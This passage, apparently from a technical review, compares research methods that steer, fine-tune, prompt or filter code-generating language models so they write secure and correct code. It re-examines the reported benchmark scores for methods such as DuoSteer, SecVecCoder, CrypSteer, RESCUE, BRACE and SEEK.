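| Security comment and SCS-Code | 26.6% | 15.2% | 55.6% |

With one attempt, the security comment lowers CodeLlama's score and SCS-Code raises it slightly. With ten attempts, the comment raises the score (secure-pass@10) by 12 points, because CodeLlama then writes correct and secure programs for more tasks, while SCS-Code raises it by less than 3. The comment also raises secure-pass@10 for the other three models.

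### Steering safety and correctness separately

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, August 2026) presents DuoSteer, a method that steers attention heads. These are small units inside each layer that carry information between tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

To find out which heads affect security, the researchers used pairs of secure and vulnerable answers that the model had written. They measured how much more likely the model was to produce the secure answer than the vulnerable one, set one head's output to zero, and measured again. If the difference shrank, that head had been promoting security.

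The zeroing test gave very different results from the more common approach of training a classifier on each head's output. A classifier can show that a head contains information about security, but not that the model uses it. The researchers ran the zeroing test on the 256 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and found almost no correlation between a classifier's accuracy and the effect of zeroing its head. For each weakness, the most influential head ranked 64th or lower by classifier accuracy.

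Steering the influential heads towards security reduced vulnerabilities but often damaged the code. On tasks prone to code injection (CWE-94), where an attacker's text runs as part of the program, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 51.0% to 33.3%, and the share of correct programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%.

DuoSteer therefore adds a second vector for correctness. The researchers built it from pairs of programs in which both were secure but only one was correct, so the difference between them would reflect correctness alone. They added each vector at its own set of heads, with its own strength. With both vectors, 37.2% of the code-injection programs were vulnerable and 27.5% were correct. For every weakness, DuoSteer had a better product score than a single vector built by contrasting secure and correct programs with programs that were neither.

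### What DuoSteer's product score can establish

Yan and Yao tested DuoSteer on 274 questions from SeCodePLT covering five weaknesses, with one program per question. They used CodeQL to assess security and GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore security problems, to assess correctness. Their joint measure is the product of the security and correctness scores.

The correctness rate C and the security rate S come from the same programs, so the true share of programs that are both correct and secure must lie between max(0, C + S − 1) and min(C, S).

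| Weakness, without → with DuoSteer | Vulnerable | Correct | Product score | Limits on the joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 48.9% → 43.0% | 40.0–67.1% → 31.4–61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 40.7% → 79.1% | 35.3–45.1% → 78.4–82.3% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 12.5% → 17.2% | 0–25.5% → 0–27.5% |
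| Certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 38.8% → 56.0% | 35.3–41.2% → 53.0–60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 20.8% → 94.1% | 0–35.3% → 94.1% |

If the graders were right, steering certainly raised the joint rate for unsafe deserialization, where loading stored data can run an attacker's code. No steered program was vulnerable, so all the correct ones were also secure, and the joint rate was exactly 94.1%. Without steering, it was at most 35.3%. The gain on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, is certain for a similar reason.

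The gain on code injection is uncertain. Of the 51 unsteered programs, 13 were correct and 25 were secure, so between 0 and 13 were both. With steering, 14 were correct and 32 were secure, so between 0 and 14 were both. The product score rose by more than a third, but the number of programs that were both correct and secure could have risen from 0 to 14 or fallen from 13 to 0. Yan and Yao had labelled every program for both properties, so they could have counted these programs directly.

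On certificate checks, which confirm that a program is connected to the right server, the joint rate rose but security did not improve. The number of correct programs rose from 21 to 31, while the number of vulnerable ones rose from 3 to 4. A reader who saw only the product score could mistake this for a security gain.

According to the paper's abstract, DuoSteer cut the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9 percentage points, but the five results average 26.1.

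#### Prompting and fine-tuning baselines

Yan and Yao also tried a prompt that listed pitfalls to avoid. On the deserialization tasks, the prompt cut the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 11.8%, but it also cut the share of correct programs from 58.8% to 15.7%. Steering a whole layer towards security left 39.2% of programs vulnerable, but 70.6% were correct. Although the prompt produced fewer vulnerable programs, at most 15.7% of its programs were both correct and secure, compared with at least 31.4% for layer steering.

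The fine-tuning baseline was the same model trained on about 5,000 of its own programs that were secure and correct. Fine-tuning helped with some weaknesses but made others worse. On cross-site scripting, the vulnerability rate rose from 54.9% to 70.6% and the correctness rate fell from 90.2% to 72.5%.

#### Settings chosen on the test questions

DuoSteer's results above are somewhat optimistic because Yan and Yao tried many combinations of heads and strengths on the test questions and reported the best one for each weakness. They describe only one fine-tuning run and one prompt template for the baselines, so steering had more chances to do well.

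They also chose settings using 100 separate pairs for each weakness, which is a fairer test of what a user could expect.

| Weakness | Product score without steering | Settings chosen on test questions | Settings chosen on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| Code injection | 12.5% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Certificate checks | 38.8% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
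| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The two largest gains remain almost unchanged, while the gain on code injection nearly disappears. Results on path traversal get worse either way. Yan and Yao suggest that steering works best when most training pairs fix the weakness in the same way. Most deserialization fixes replaced one dangerous library call, whereas most path-traversal fixes followed no single pattern. With only five weaknesses to compare, this explanation is plausible but untested.

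The 94.1% also depends on how the model selects tokens. The main tests always took the most likely token. When the researchers sampled tokens with some randomness, as many coding tools do, DuoSteer's product score on deserialization was 39.6%, still far above the unsteered model's 9.7% with the same sampling.

Functional tests were available for three of the weaknesses, and they support the model judge's verdict on the direction of each change. The share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% on deserialization and from 43.1% to 51.0% on code injection. The code injection figures are much higher than the judge's 25.5% and 27.5%, but they still don't show whether the joint rate rose.

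The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where the product score rose for all five weaknesses. By the same limits, only the gain on cross-site scripting is certain.

DuoSteer also uses different vectors and settings for each weakness, so a coding tool would have to know which weakness a request is likely to lead to before it could steer the model. Constrained decoding similarly depends on someone recognising the danger in advance.

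### Adding and subtracting trained weights

SecVecCoder, the method in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (July 2026), makes its change once, before anyone uses the model. It starts with two fine-tuned copies of a base model. One learns to prefer the secure program in each of He and Vechev's 803 pairs, and the other learns to prefer the vulnerable one. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy shows what that copy learned. The final model combines the two differences:

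```
secure change      = secure copy − base model
vulnerable change  = vulnerable copy − base model
final model        = base model + secure change − 1.5 × vulnerable change
```

Subtraction works only if the two copies have learned different things. The researchers checked this using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the similarity between the secure and vulnerable changes ranged from 0.33 to 0.77. Both copies had mostly learned the same general things about writing code, so subtracting one change would remove much of what the other had added.

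SecVecCoder instead trains with localized preference optimization, which focuses on the tokens that differ between the secure and vulnerable programs. This method made the two changes point in largely opposite directions in the Qwen and DeepSeek models (similarities of −0.52 to −0.73) and in nearly perpendicular directions in the StarCoder2 models.

The researchers tested six models on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks that involve weaknesses from the training data and 12 tasks that involve other CWE entries. The table gives secure-pass@1.

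| Model | Base | SafeCoder | SecVecCoder | Base, other CWEs | SafeCoder, other CWEs | SecVecCoder, other CWEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 77.9% | 90.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% | 36.7% | 67.7% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 69.4% | 73.4% | 57.5% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 79.3% | 68.2% | 51.3% | 63.3% | 68.7% |
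| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 64.5% | 74.8% | 44.2% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 68.0% | 70.6% | 46.7% | 78.3% | 48.7% |

SecVecCoder beat the base model every time, and on the main tasks it beat all five rival methods on every model except DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable fell from 21.2% to 1.2%. Removing the subtraction from the formula lowered the joint score on the main tasks by an average of 11.1 points, and removing the secure change lowered it by 8.0 points. Training took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on one GPU, at most an eighth of the time SafeCoder needed.

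In several more cases from the same experiments, a higher security rate came with a lower joint score. On the main tasks with StarCoder2-3B, the hardening method DeepGuard had a security rate of 99.2%, compared with 81.4% for SecVecCoder. But only 60.0% of DeepGuard's programs worked, so its joint score was 59.5%, below both SecVecCoder's 74.8% and the base model's 61.2%. The gap between security rate and joint score was even wider for SCoDE, which alters how the model chooses tokens. On the other CWEs, SCoDE raised the same model's security rate from 69.2% to 97.7% but lowered its joint score from 44.2% to 17.7%.

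These percentages come from only a few tasks. The researchers drew 100 programs for each task, but at a setting that makes a model's outputs nearly identical, so a single task can move the score by about 6 points on the main set and 8 on the other. They also chose the multiplier of 1.5 because it gave the best average on the 17 main tasks, which favours SecVecCoder in that comparison.

The 12 other tasks avoid that problem, but some are similar to the main ones. One asks for C code that returns the value at a user-chosen position in a list, and a main task asks for almost the same thing. The two tasks have different CWE numbers because CWE-119 covers memory errors in general, while CWE-125 covers reading past the end of a block of memory.

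SafeCoder's results also differ sharply between studies. In the SecVecCoder study, it beat all six base models on the main tasks, but in Wendlinger and colleagues' tests it cut CodeLlama's joint score on CodeGuard+ from 42.1% to 25.5%. Prompt format may explain part of the difference. SafeCoder trains models to follow written requests, which is how the SecVecCoder study phrased its tasks, while Wendlinger and colleagues gave models unfinished code to complete. The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of prompt format.

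### One direction for many cryptographic repairs

In *Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026), Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues tested whether a single vector could prevent several kinds of mistake in code that uses cryptographic libraries. They covered ten mistakes, such as predictable keys, short keys and broken hash functions, in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python.

CrypSteer uses 48,000 pairs of programs that differ only in one cryptographic choice to find a direction for steering a model's activations. For each of the 12,000 programs behind these pairs, it subtracts the activations for the misuse from those for the secure version. The average size of this difference varies by a factor of 14 to 23 between types of repair, so a plain average would mostly reflect the largest differences. CrypSteer therefore scales every difference to the same length, then finds the main directions along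 which the differences lie and selects one that agrees with as many of the ten types of repair as possible.

The researchers generated 6,000 programs from each model with and without steering.

| Model, without → with CrypSteer | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
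| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

A program counts as "valid" if it parses or compiles, imports what it needs, and makes the required library calls with suitable arguments. This is a weaker standard than passing functional tests. A valid program could still return the wrong answer, so the last column is not secure-pass@1. Even by this weaker standard, the combined score rose only 44% to 73% as much as security did. The combined gain was statistically significant for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder.

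Lu and colleagues also built a vector from their own pairs using SCS-Code's method of asking the model to choose (A) or (B). On Llama 3.1, CrypSteer scored higher than this vector on security (77.1% to 75.5%) but lower on the combined score (57.2% to 58.5%). On the other four models, CrypSteer scored higher on both. All the vectors used the same layer and strength, which may not have suited SCS-Code. CrypSteer's last step also adds little, since simply averaging the scaled differences gave combined scores statistically indistinguishable from CrypSteer's on all five models.

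The most useful result is that a single vector can help without anyone identifying the exact mistake in advance, at least within cryptography. When the researchers built the vector without any pairs for one type of mistake and then tested it on that type, the combined score still rose on every model, by 1.6 to 8.6 points.

### Whether security and correctness are separate inside a model

The measurements suggest that security and correctness are mostly separate directions inside a model, with some differences between models and weaknesses. If they were the same direction, steering towards one would improve both, and if they were opposites, every gain in security would reduce correctness.

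Wendlinger and colleagues built a correctness vector from working programs and copies with small bugs added, and compared it with their security vector. The cosine similarity was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and 0.09 in Llama 2, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular. It was higher in the coding models, at 0.19 in CodeLlama, 0.30 in StarCoder2 and 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder. Yan and Yao compared their vectors head by head in Llama 3.1. At the heads that most affected security, the average similarity ranged from about −0.20 for path traversal to 0.15 for code injection.

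Both studies therefore found that the security and correctness directions are roughly perpendicular in Llama 3.1, even though they built their vectors from different data and measured them in different parts of the model. But steering towards security can still affect correctness, because later layers combine activations in complicated ways and a large enough push in any direction can stop a model from writing sensible code. On Llama 3.1, strong steering either towards or away from security reduced correctness.

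Higher similarity also does not predict that both scores will improve together. When Wendlinger and colleagues steered the models towards security, correctness improved for DeepSeek-Coder, which had the highest similarity, but also for Llama 3.1, whose similarity was near zero. It did not improve for CodeLlama or StarCoder2.

DuoSteer gives more direct evidence that separate control helps, because two vectors did better than one combined vector. Yan and Yao attribute this partly to different heads driving security and correctness. That explanation is incomplete, since the gain was largest on deserialization, where the two sets of 64 heads had 25 in common.

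The SecVecCoder and CrypSteer studies did not measure a correctness direction, but both found that steering too strongly toward security can damage the code. Raising SecVecCoder's multiplier eventually reduced functionality in several models. Doubling CrypSteer's strength reduced validity on all but one model and lowered the combined score on four of the five. Lu and colleagues suggest adding a second vector to restore validity, which would resemble DuoSteer.

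Security is not a single direction either. In Lu and colleagues' data, repairs of the same mistake in different languages had an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, while repairs of different mistakes in the same language averaged only 0.10 to 0.13. That small overlap was just enough for one vector to help with most of the mistakes.

### The limit to small open models

All the models in these four studies are open and have between 1.3 billion and 16 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, and combining weights requires access to the weights themselves, so outside researchers cannot try either method on commercial models such as Claude or GPT. The companies that run those models could, but none of the four studies includes such a test.

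Wendlinger and colleagues expect their results to carry over to larger models because other researchers have found similar internal directions in models of different sizes. But even if a larger model has a similar direction, steering may help it less, because a stronger model may already avoid the mistakes that steering corrects in a weaker one.

For now, choosing a better model helps more than steering a small one. SCS-Code's highest secure-pass@1 on CWEval was 20.1%, while GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, scored about 50% without any hardening in Peng and colleagues' tests.

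## Experiments on training, decoding, retrieval and test feedback

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do not change the main model's weights or activations. They select among the programs it generates, replace some of its tokens, put security advice in its prompt, or give it the results of security tests. Their findings differ on whether improving security necessarily reduces correctness.

### Picking one program out of twenty

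In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, a second model that scores a program block by block as it is written. They created the training labels by comparing vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, marking the blocks that the fix changed as vulnerable and the rest as secure.

A block's score, r, is the reward model's probability that the block is secure minus its probability that the block is vulnerable, given the code above it. The score for a program is an average in which risky blocks count for more:

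```
weight of block i  =  exp(−r_i / τ) / sum over blocks of exp(−r_j / τ)
program score      =  sum over blocks of (weight × r)
```

Suppose a program has one block that scores 0.9 and another that scores −0.5. The plain average is 0.2, but with τ set to 1 the weighted score is −0.22, because the risky block carries 80% of the weight.

Yu and colleagues generated 20 programs for each CWEval task and used reward models to choose one. They tried SecCodePRM, which is built on a model with 7 billion parameters, and a general reward model from the Qwen family that had no security training.

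| Generator and selection | Correct | Correct and secure | Works but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, baseline | 56.81% | 32.65% | 24.16% |
| With general reward model | 57.14% | 38.66% | 18.48% |
| With SecCodePRM | 59.66% | 42.86% | 16.80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, baseline | 67.06% | 41.64% | 25.42% |
| With general reward model | 73.11% | 47.90% | 25.21% |
| With SecCodePRM | 78.15% | 54.62% | 23.53% |

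Correctness and the joint score rose together, and Yu and colleagues conclude that correctness and security support each other. But the general reward model accounts for about half of the joint gain on the larger generator and more than half on the smaller one. On the larger generator, SecCodePRM raised the joint score by 13 points but reduced working but vulnerable programs by only 2, so the gain came mostly from picking more programs that worked.

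The paper describes the baseline as ranking by probability, but the baseline's figures match the average over all 20 candidates, the expected score of a random pick. SecCodePRM's advantage over the baseline therefore requires generating 19 extra programs and scoring all 20. On the smaller generator, SecCodePRM's single pick succeeded about as often as five random picks included at least one success (43.0%).

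Selecting among programs does not change them, but selection could still favor broken ones, such as the empty `read_file`. The rise in correctness suggests that this was uncommon here. The problem could matter more if developers used SecCodePRM's scores to train a code generator, because the generator could learn to write empty functions. Yu and colleagues propose such training but did not try it.

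### A small security model that can abstain

In co-decoding, a small model trained on secure code proposes tokens while the main model writes. An earlier method, CoSec+, accepts a proposed token if the main model's probability for it is more than 0.3 times the small model's. Otherwise the main model chooses the token.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoGATE* that this rule favours proposals the small model is less sure of. Suppose the main model gives a token a probability of 10%. If the small model gives it 90%, the ratio is 0.11 and the rule rejects it. If the small model gives it only 20%, the ratio is 0.5 and the rule accepts it.

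CoGATE first checks the small model's confidence and uses only the main model if that confidence is low. One version measures confidence by the small model's highest token probability, and the other by entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over all tokens. The table shows results for the entropy version on three of the six models tested.

| No hardening → CoSec+ → CoGATE | HumanEval pass@1 | Security rate, He and Vechev's tasks | CWEval joint, one attempt | CWEval joint, ten attempts |
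|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 11.6% → 16.7% → 16.4% | 40.9% → 56.4% → 37.7% | 8.1% → 10.0% → 11.1% | 27.9% → 31.0% → 33.3% |
| StarCoder-7B | 19.5% → 16.5% → 15.2% | 70.8% → 77.2% → 82.6% | 10.9% → 12.7% → 13.1% | 29.6% → 32.8% → 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% → 68.2% → 70.9% | 69.6% → 68.0% → 70.5% | 13.6% → 16.4% → 19.8% | 41.0% → 44.2% → 56.8% |

The joint score rose on all six models, including StarCoder-1B, whose security rate fell, and StarCoder-7B, whose HumanEval score fell. These separate security and correctness scores come from other tasks and do not account for the increase.

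Hu and colleagues tested the gate more directly by taking unfinished programs, varying whether the small model could intervene at a single token, and completing each version 25 times. Intervening at low confidence made a correct and secure program less likely. A threshold between about 0.5 and 0.7 worked best. Above 0.9, the small model almost never intervened.

The absolute scores in Hu and colleagues' tests are oddly low. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 13.6% on CWEval without hardening, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 32.65% in Yu and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues limited each program to 256 tokens, which may have cut some short. A gain from 13.6% to 19.8% might not carry over to a setup where the model starts above 30%.

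The gate adds almost no computation to CoSec+. However, CoGATE needs more computation than the main model alone because it runs a second model of 350 million to 1.5 billion parameters throughout generation. That second model needs its own security training and must use the same tokens as the main model.

### Retrieving guidelines and examples

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) built a collection of security advice from 704 vulnerabilities and their fixes. GPT-4o summarised the fixes for each weakness type into guidelines. A separate program analysis trimmed the code examples to the lines connected with each fix, cutting their average length from about 90 lines to 17.

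When a request arrives, RESCUE works as follows:

1. The model drafts a program and describes what could make an implementation vulnerable.
2. A search compares this description and the draft's library calls with the known weakness types, then looks for a relevant code example.
3. The model writes the program again with the matching guidelines and example in its prompt.

Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE and five other methods on CodeGuard+, with 100 programs per task. SecCoder retrieves a similar secure example, Codexity rewrites code after a scan, and INDICT has models critique the code for security and helpfulness. CoSec is the predecessor of CoSec+. The table shows average changes from the unaided model, in percentage points.

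| Method | Models | Security rate | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCUE | 6 | +9.4 | −2.7 | +6.3 |
| SafeCoder | 3 | +7.3 | −7.9 | +1.5 |
| SecCoder | 6 | +1.0 | −3.9 | −1.2 |
| Codexity | 6 | +6.1 | −7.4 | −1.7 |
| CoSec | 3 | −3.1 | −9.4 | −5.2 |
| INDICT | 6 | +15.9 | −43.5 | −23.0 |

INDICT improved the security rate most and did the most damage to the joint score.

RESCUE reduced correctness on average, but not on every model. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, pass@1 rose from 83.3% to 86.2%, the security rate from 61.3% to 72.1% and the joint score from 51.2% to 64.8%. All three scores also rose on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the joint score rose from 59.3% to 65.1%, but pass@1 fell from 88.3% to 80.6%.

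The form of the advice also affects correctness. When Shi and Zhang replaced RESCUE's guidelines and trimmed examples with the original, untrimmed data, all three models they tested wrote correct code less often than they did with no advice. For Llama 3.1 8B, pass@1 was 73.3% with the untrimmed data, 77.6% with RESCUE and 82.8% with no advice. Long examples contain code for other tasks, which can distract a model from its own task.

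RESCUE raised the joint score of five models by an average of 8.7 points on weakness types in its collection and 3.9 points on others. It also raised the joint score on CWEval's Python, C and C++ tasks for all three models tested, for example from 52.8% to 65.4% for DeepSeek-V3. Because CWEval tests security by running attacks, this result shows that the gains do not depend on CodeQL.

With its steps run one after another, RESCUE took 2.4 to 4 times as long as writing the first draft alone.

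### Naming the risk before writing the code

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* presents BRACE, which uses a selector model, Gemma4-31B, to predict from the request which CWE entries might apply. BRACE discards any entries that are not in the official list and adds the official descriptions and countermeasures for the rest to the prompt, without code examples. The main model then writes the program.

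The researchers compared BRACE with RESCUE, CodeGuarder and a plain instruction to write secure code. CodeGuarder retrieves three causes of vulnerabilities, with example code, from a large database. The researchers ran six open models on all 119 CWEval tasks, with ten attempts each, and timed four of the models.

| Guidance, average of six models | A program that works | A program that is secure | One program that is both | Time relative to plain instruction |
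|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 54.3% | 49.7% | Not reported |
| Plain instruction | 80.8% | 66.4% | 61.9% | 1 |
| CodeGuarder | 76.6% | 64.7% | 58.1% | 1.2–1.4 |
| RESCUE | 78.4% | 70.5% | 64.7% | 2.8–3.6 |
| BRACE | 78.9% | 75.8% | 69.6% | 2.0–2.2, or 1.5–1.9 with saved predictions |

The plain instruction achieved more than half of BRACE's joint gain with almost no loss of correctness. CodeGuarder was slower than the plain instruction and scored lower on all three measures.

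The effect of the plain instruction depended on the model. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's joint score from 71.4% to 87.4% without reducing correctness. On that model, RESCUE also reached 87.4% and BRACE reached 89.1%, only two tasks more. On the much smaller Gemma3-4B, the plain instruction left the joint score at 30.3% and lowered the share of tasks with a working program from 62.2% to 58.0%. BRACE raised that model's joint score to 42.9%.

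BRACE has an advantage on small models because its selector is always Gemma4-31B, while RESCUE has the small model analyse the task. Gemma4-31B named the exact weakness in its first three guesses on 58% of tasks, compared with 9% for Gemma3-4B. When Gemma4-31B also wrote the code, BRACE lost this advantage, and RESCUE had the higher joint score, 86.6% to 82.4%. Each method produced a secure program on 87.4% of tasks, but RESCUE produced a working one on 90.8% and BRACE on 86.6%.

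#### The cost on whole applications

Ten attempts can hide a loss of correctness, but the BaxBench experiment allowed only one. Gemma4-31B wrote backends in Python, JavaScript and Go, and the published percentages correspond to 308 applications:

| Applications | No guidance | Plain instruction | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and secure | 104 | 115 | 130 |
| Works but vulnerable | 99 | 84 | 61 |
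| Secure but broken | 17 | 23 | 26 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 88 | 86 | 91 |

With BRACE, 26 more applications were both correct and secure, and the number that worked but had a vulnerability fell by 38, so 12 fewer worked overall. The correctness rate fell from 65.9% to 62.0%, while the security rate rose from 39.3% to 50.7%.

The changes in correctness and security varied by language. In JavaScript, correctness fell by 8 percentage points and security rose by 7, so the joint score hardly changed (34.8% to 35.7%). In Go, correctness rose by nearly 5 points and the joint score rose from 28.6% to 48.8%.

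A separate correctness benchmark would not have shown the overall loss. On HumanEval, average pass@1 across four other models was 79.7% without guidance and 79.9% with BRACE.

### Searching among related weaknesses

*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) attaches 964 real vulnerabilities and their fixes to a graph of 969 CWE entries. A planner model predicts the likely weaknesses and writes a short example of each. SEEK then searches only the predicted entries and their more specific children, such as the separate entries for `../` and absolute paths under path traversal.

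A second model call checks the results and can trigger one new plan. If nothing useful remains, the main model gets the original request. Gadey and colleagues tested five models on CodeGuard+.

| Model, without → with SEEK | pass@1 | Security rate | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 93.6% → 89.6% | 68.9% → 85.5% | 64.7% → 77.4% |
| Gemma3-27B | 83.8% → 81.1% | 65.3% → 72.1% | 55.5% → 63.0% |
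| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.1% → 81.7% | 68.7% → 83.0% | 61.3% → 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 88.1% → 82.1% | 69.5% → 78.2% | 60.9% → 65.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 88.1% → 87.9% | 68.7% → 76.4% | 63.2% → 68.5% |

On every model, SEEK raised security and the joint score but lowered correctness. However, it was compared with a request that does not mention security. In the BRACE experiments, a plain security instruction alone raised Gemma4-31B's joint score on CWEval from 60.5% to 79.0%, so some of SEEK's gain may come from mentioning security.

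The graph accounts for the smaller part of the gain. When an ordinary search of the whole collection replaced it, Gemma4-31B had a joint score of 73.4% and kept about two thirds of the full gain.

Gadey and colleagues also report a joint score of 85.2% on 23 tasks whose weakness types have no examples in the graph, and take this as evidence that SEEK generalises. They give no score without SEEK for those tasks. The tasks may be easier than the rest, since 85.2% is higher than SEEK's best overall score.

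To compare SEEK with RESCUE, Gadey and colleagues took RESCUE's scores from Shi and Zhang's paper. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the generator, SEEK scored 69.6% and RESCUE 65.1%. But SEEK's planning and checking steps always ran on a newer model, Gemma4-31B, and the unaided generator also scored 2 points higher in Gadey and colleagues' setup than in Shi and Zhang's.

On CyberSecEval, which measures only security, the reported scores are 79.45% for SEEK and 79.40% for CodeGuarder. SEEK's score pools all the tasks, while CodeGuarder's is the average of its scores for three languages. Averaging both by language puts CodeGuarder slightly ahead, 79.4% to 79.1%.

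In a timing test on one task, SEEK took 32 seconds with Gemma4-31B, about 2.4 times as long as writing only the final program, and 22 seconds with Gemma3-27B, about 2.9 times as long.

### Showing the model security tests

Unlike general advice about a danger, a failed test shows that a particular program has a problem. Liang and colleagues studied test feedback on 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks, using four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

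They split each task's functional and security tests into a visible set and a hidden set, and used only the hidden set for the final verdict. The two sets cover different behaviour or attacks. For `read_file`, a visible test might try `../secret.txt` and a hidden test might try an absolute path, so code that blocks only the visible attack would fail the hidden test.

Putting all the visible tests in the prompt before the model wrote anything raised the hidden joint score by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The score rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but fell for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on SALLM, a set of Python security tasks, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on CodeGuard+. Tests can clarify a request, but they also lengthen the prompt and can lead a model to focus on particular values.

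The feedback experiment isolates the effect of repair more cleanly because Liang and colleagues gave the same first program from each model to several repair procedures. Each procedure allowed up to two revisions and stopped once the program passed the visible tests. Fixed raw feedback gave the model every error message. Structured feedback gave it at most two failures per round, with security failures first.

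| Feedback on 465 first programs | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Fixed raw | 83 | 3 | 80 |

Here, success means passing all the hidden tests of both kinds. In a direct comparison, the two types of feedback tied 453 times and each won six times, so how the researchers presented the failures made almost no difference.

Feedback can repair only programs that fail a visible test. A program that passes every visible test gets no feedback, even if a hidden attack would break it. On CodeGuard+, only 21 of 110 first programs failed a visible test, and feedback repaired four of those 21.

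Writing the security tests requires someone to know the danger in advance, as constrained decoding does. Liang and colleagues used language models to help build the tests for two of the benchmarks. They then required a secure program to pass and a vulnerable one to fail, and three doctoral students reviewed the results.

### Whether security has to cost correctness

CWEval's secure reference solutions pass every test, so its tasks do not force a choice between security and correctness. If a method makes a model's code less correct on these tasks, the loss comes from how the method affects the model.

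Choosing among finished programs leaves each one as the model wrote it, so it avoids the loss of correctness that altering the output can cause. This helps explain why SecCodePRM could raise both correctness and the joint score. Methods that alter the output can also raise correctness. RESCUE did so on two models, BRACE did so in Go, and steering did so on some models.

Using a stronger model does not reliably prevent the loss of correctness either. RESCUE improved correctness on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but reduced it by nearly 8 points on the 32-billion-parameter version. SEEK reduced correctness by 4 points on Gemma4-31B and by 6 on Qwen3.5-35B. However, the plain instruction reduced correctness on Gemma3-4B but not on Qwen3.6-27B, which suggests that strength can help.

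Extra computation helps when it is used to find programs that work. Liang and colleagues used it to run functional and security tests, and structured feedback broke none of the successful programs. SecCodePRM used it to choose from 20 candidates. Codexity and INDICT used it for repeated revisions but lost correctness. PromSec's loop, which checks only for weaknesses, also lost correctness in the earlier retests.

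The most likely explanation is that correctness suffers when a method is designed to make code more secure without reliably checking that the program still works. No study has tested this directly by adding and removing functional tests while keeping the rest of the method the same.

#### Comparisons with equal budgets

Few of these experiments keep the model, tasks and computation equal.

| Comparison | Main model | Tasks | Computation | Difference in joint score |
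|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM and general reward model | Same | Same | 20 candidates each | +4.2 and +6.7 points |
| CoGATE (entropy) and CoSec+, one attempt | Same | Same | Nearly equal | +0.4 to +3.4 points |
| Structured and fixed raw test feedback | Same, with the same first program | Same | Same limits | None |
| SecCodePRM and a random candidate | Same | Same | 20 programs against 1 | +10.2 and +13.0 points |
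| RESCUE and the unaided model | Same | Same | 2.4 to 4 times as long | +6.3 points on average |
| BRACE and RESCUE, ten attempts | Same, but BRACE adds a 31B selector | Same | BRACE is faster | +4.9 points on average |
| SEEK and RESCUE on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Same, but SEEK adds a 31B planner | Same benchmark, separate studies | Not matched | +4.5 points |

The differences under equal budgets are small compared with the gains from increasing the budget. In the BRACE experiments, for example, RESCUE took about three times as long as the plain instruction and scored 2.8 points higher. A developer could instead use that time to generate several programs with the plain instruction and pick one with a reward model. None of the retrieval studies includes that baseline.

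## Audits of scanners, tests and reporting rules

A joint score such as secure-pass@1 miscounts a program when a scanner passes it despite a vulnerability, or when a faulty test rejects it even though it is good. Several studies have audited scanners and tests using hand inspection, real attacks and deliberately bad solutions. Some of the errors they found are larger than the gains that hardening papers report.

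### Three scanners on the same programs

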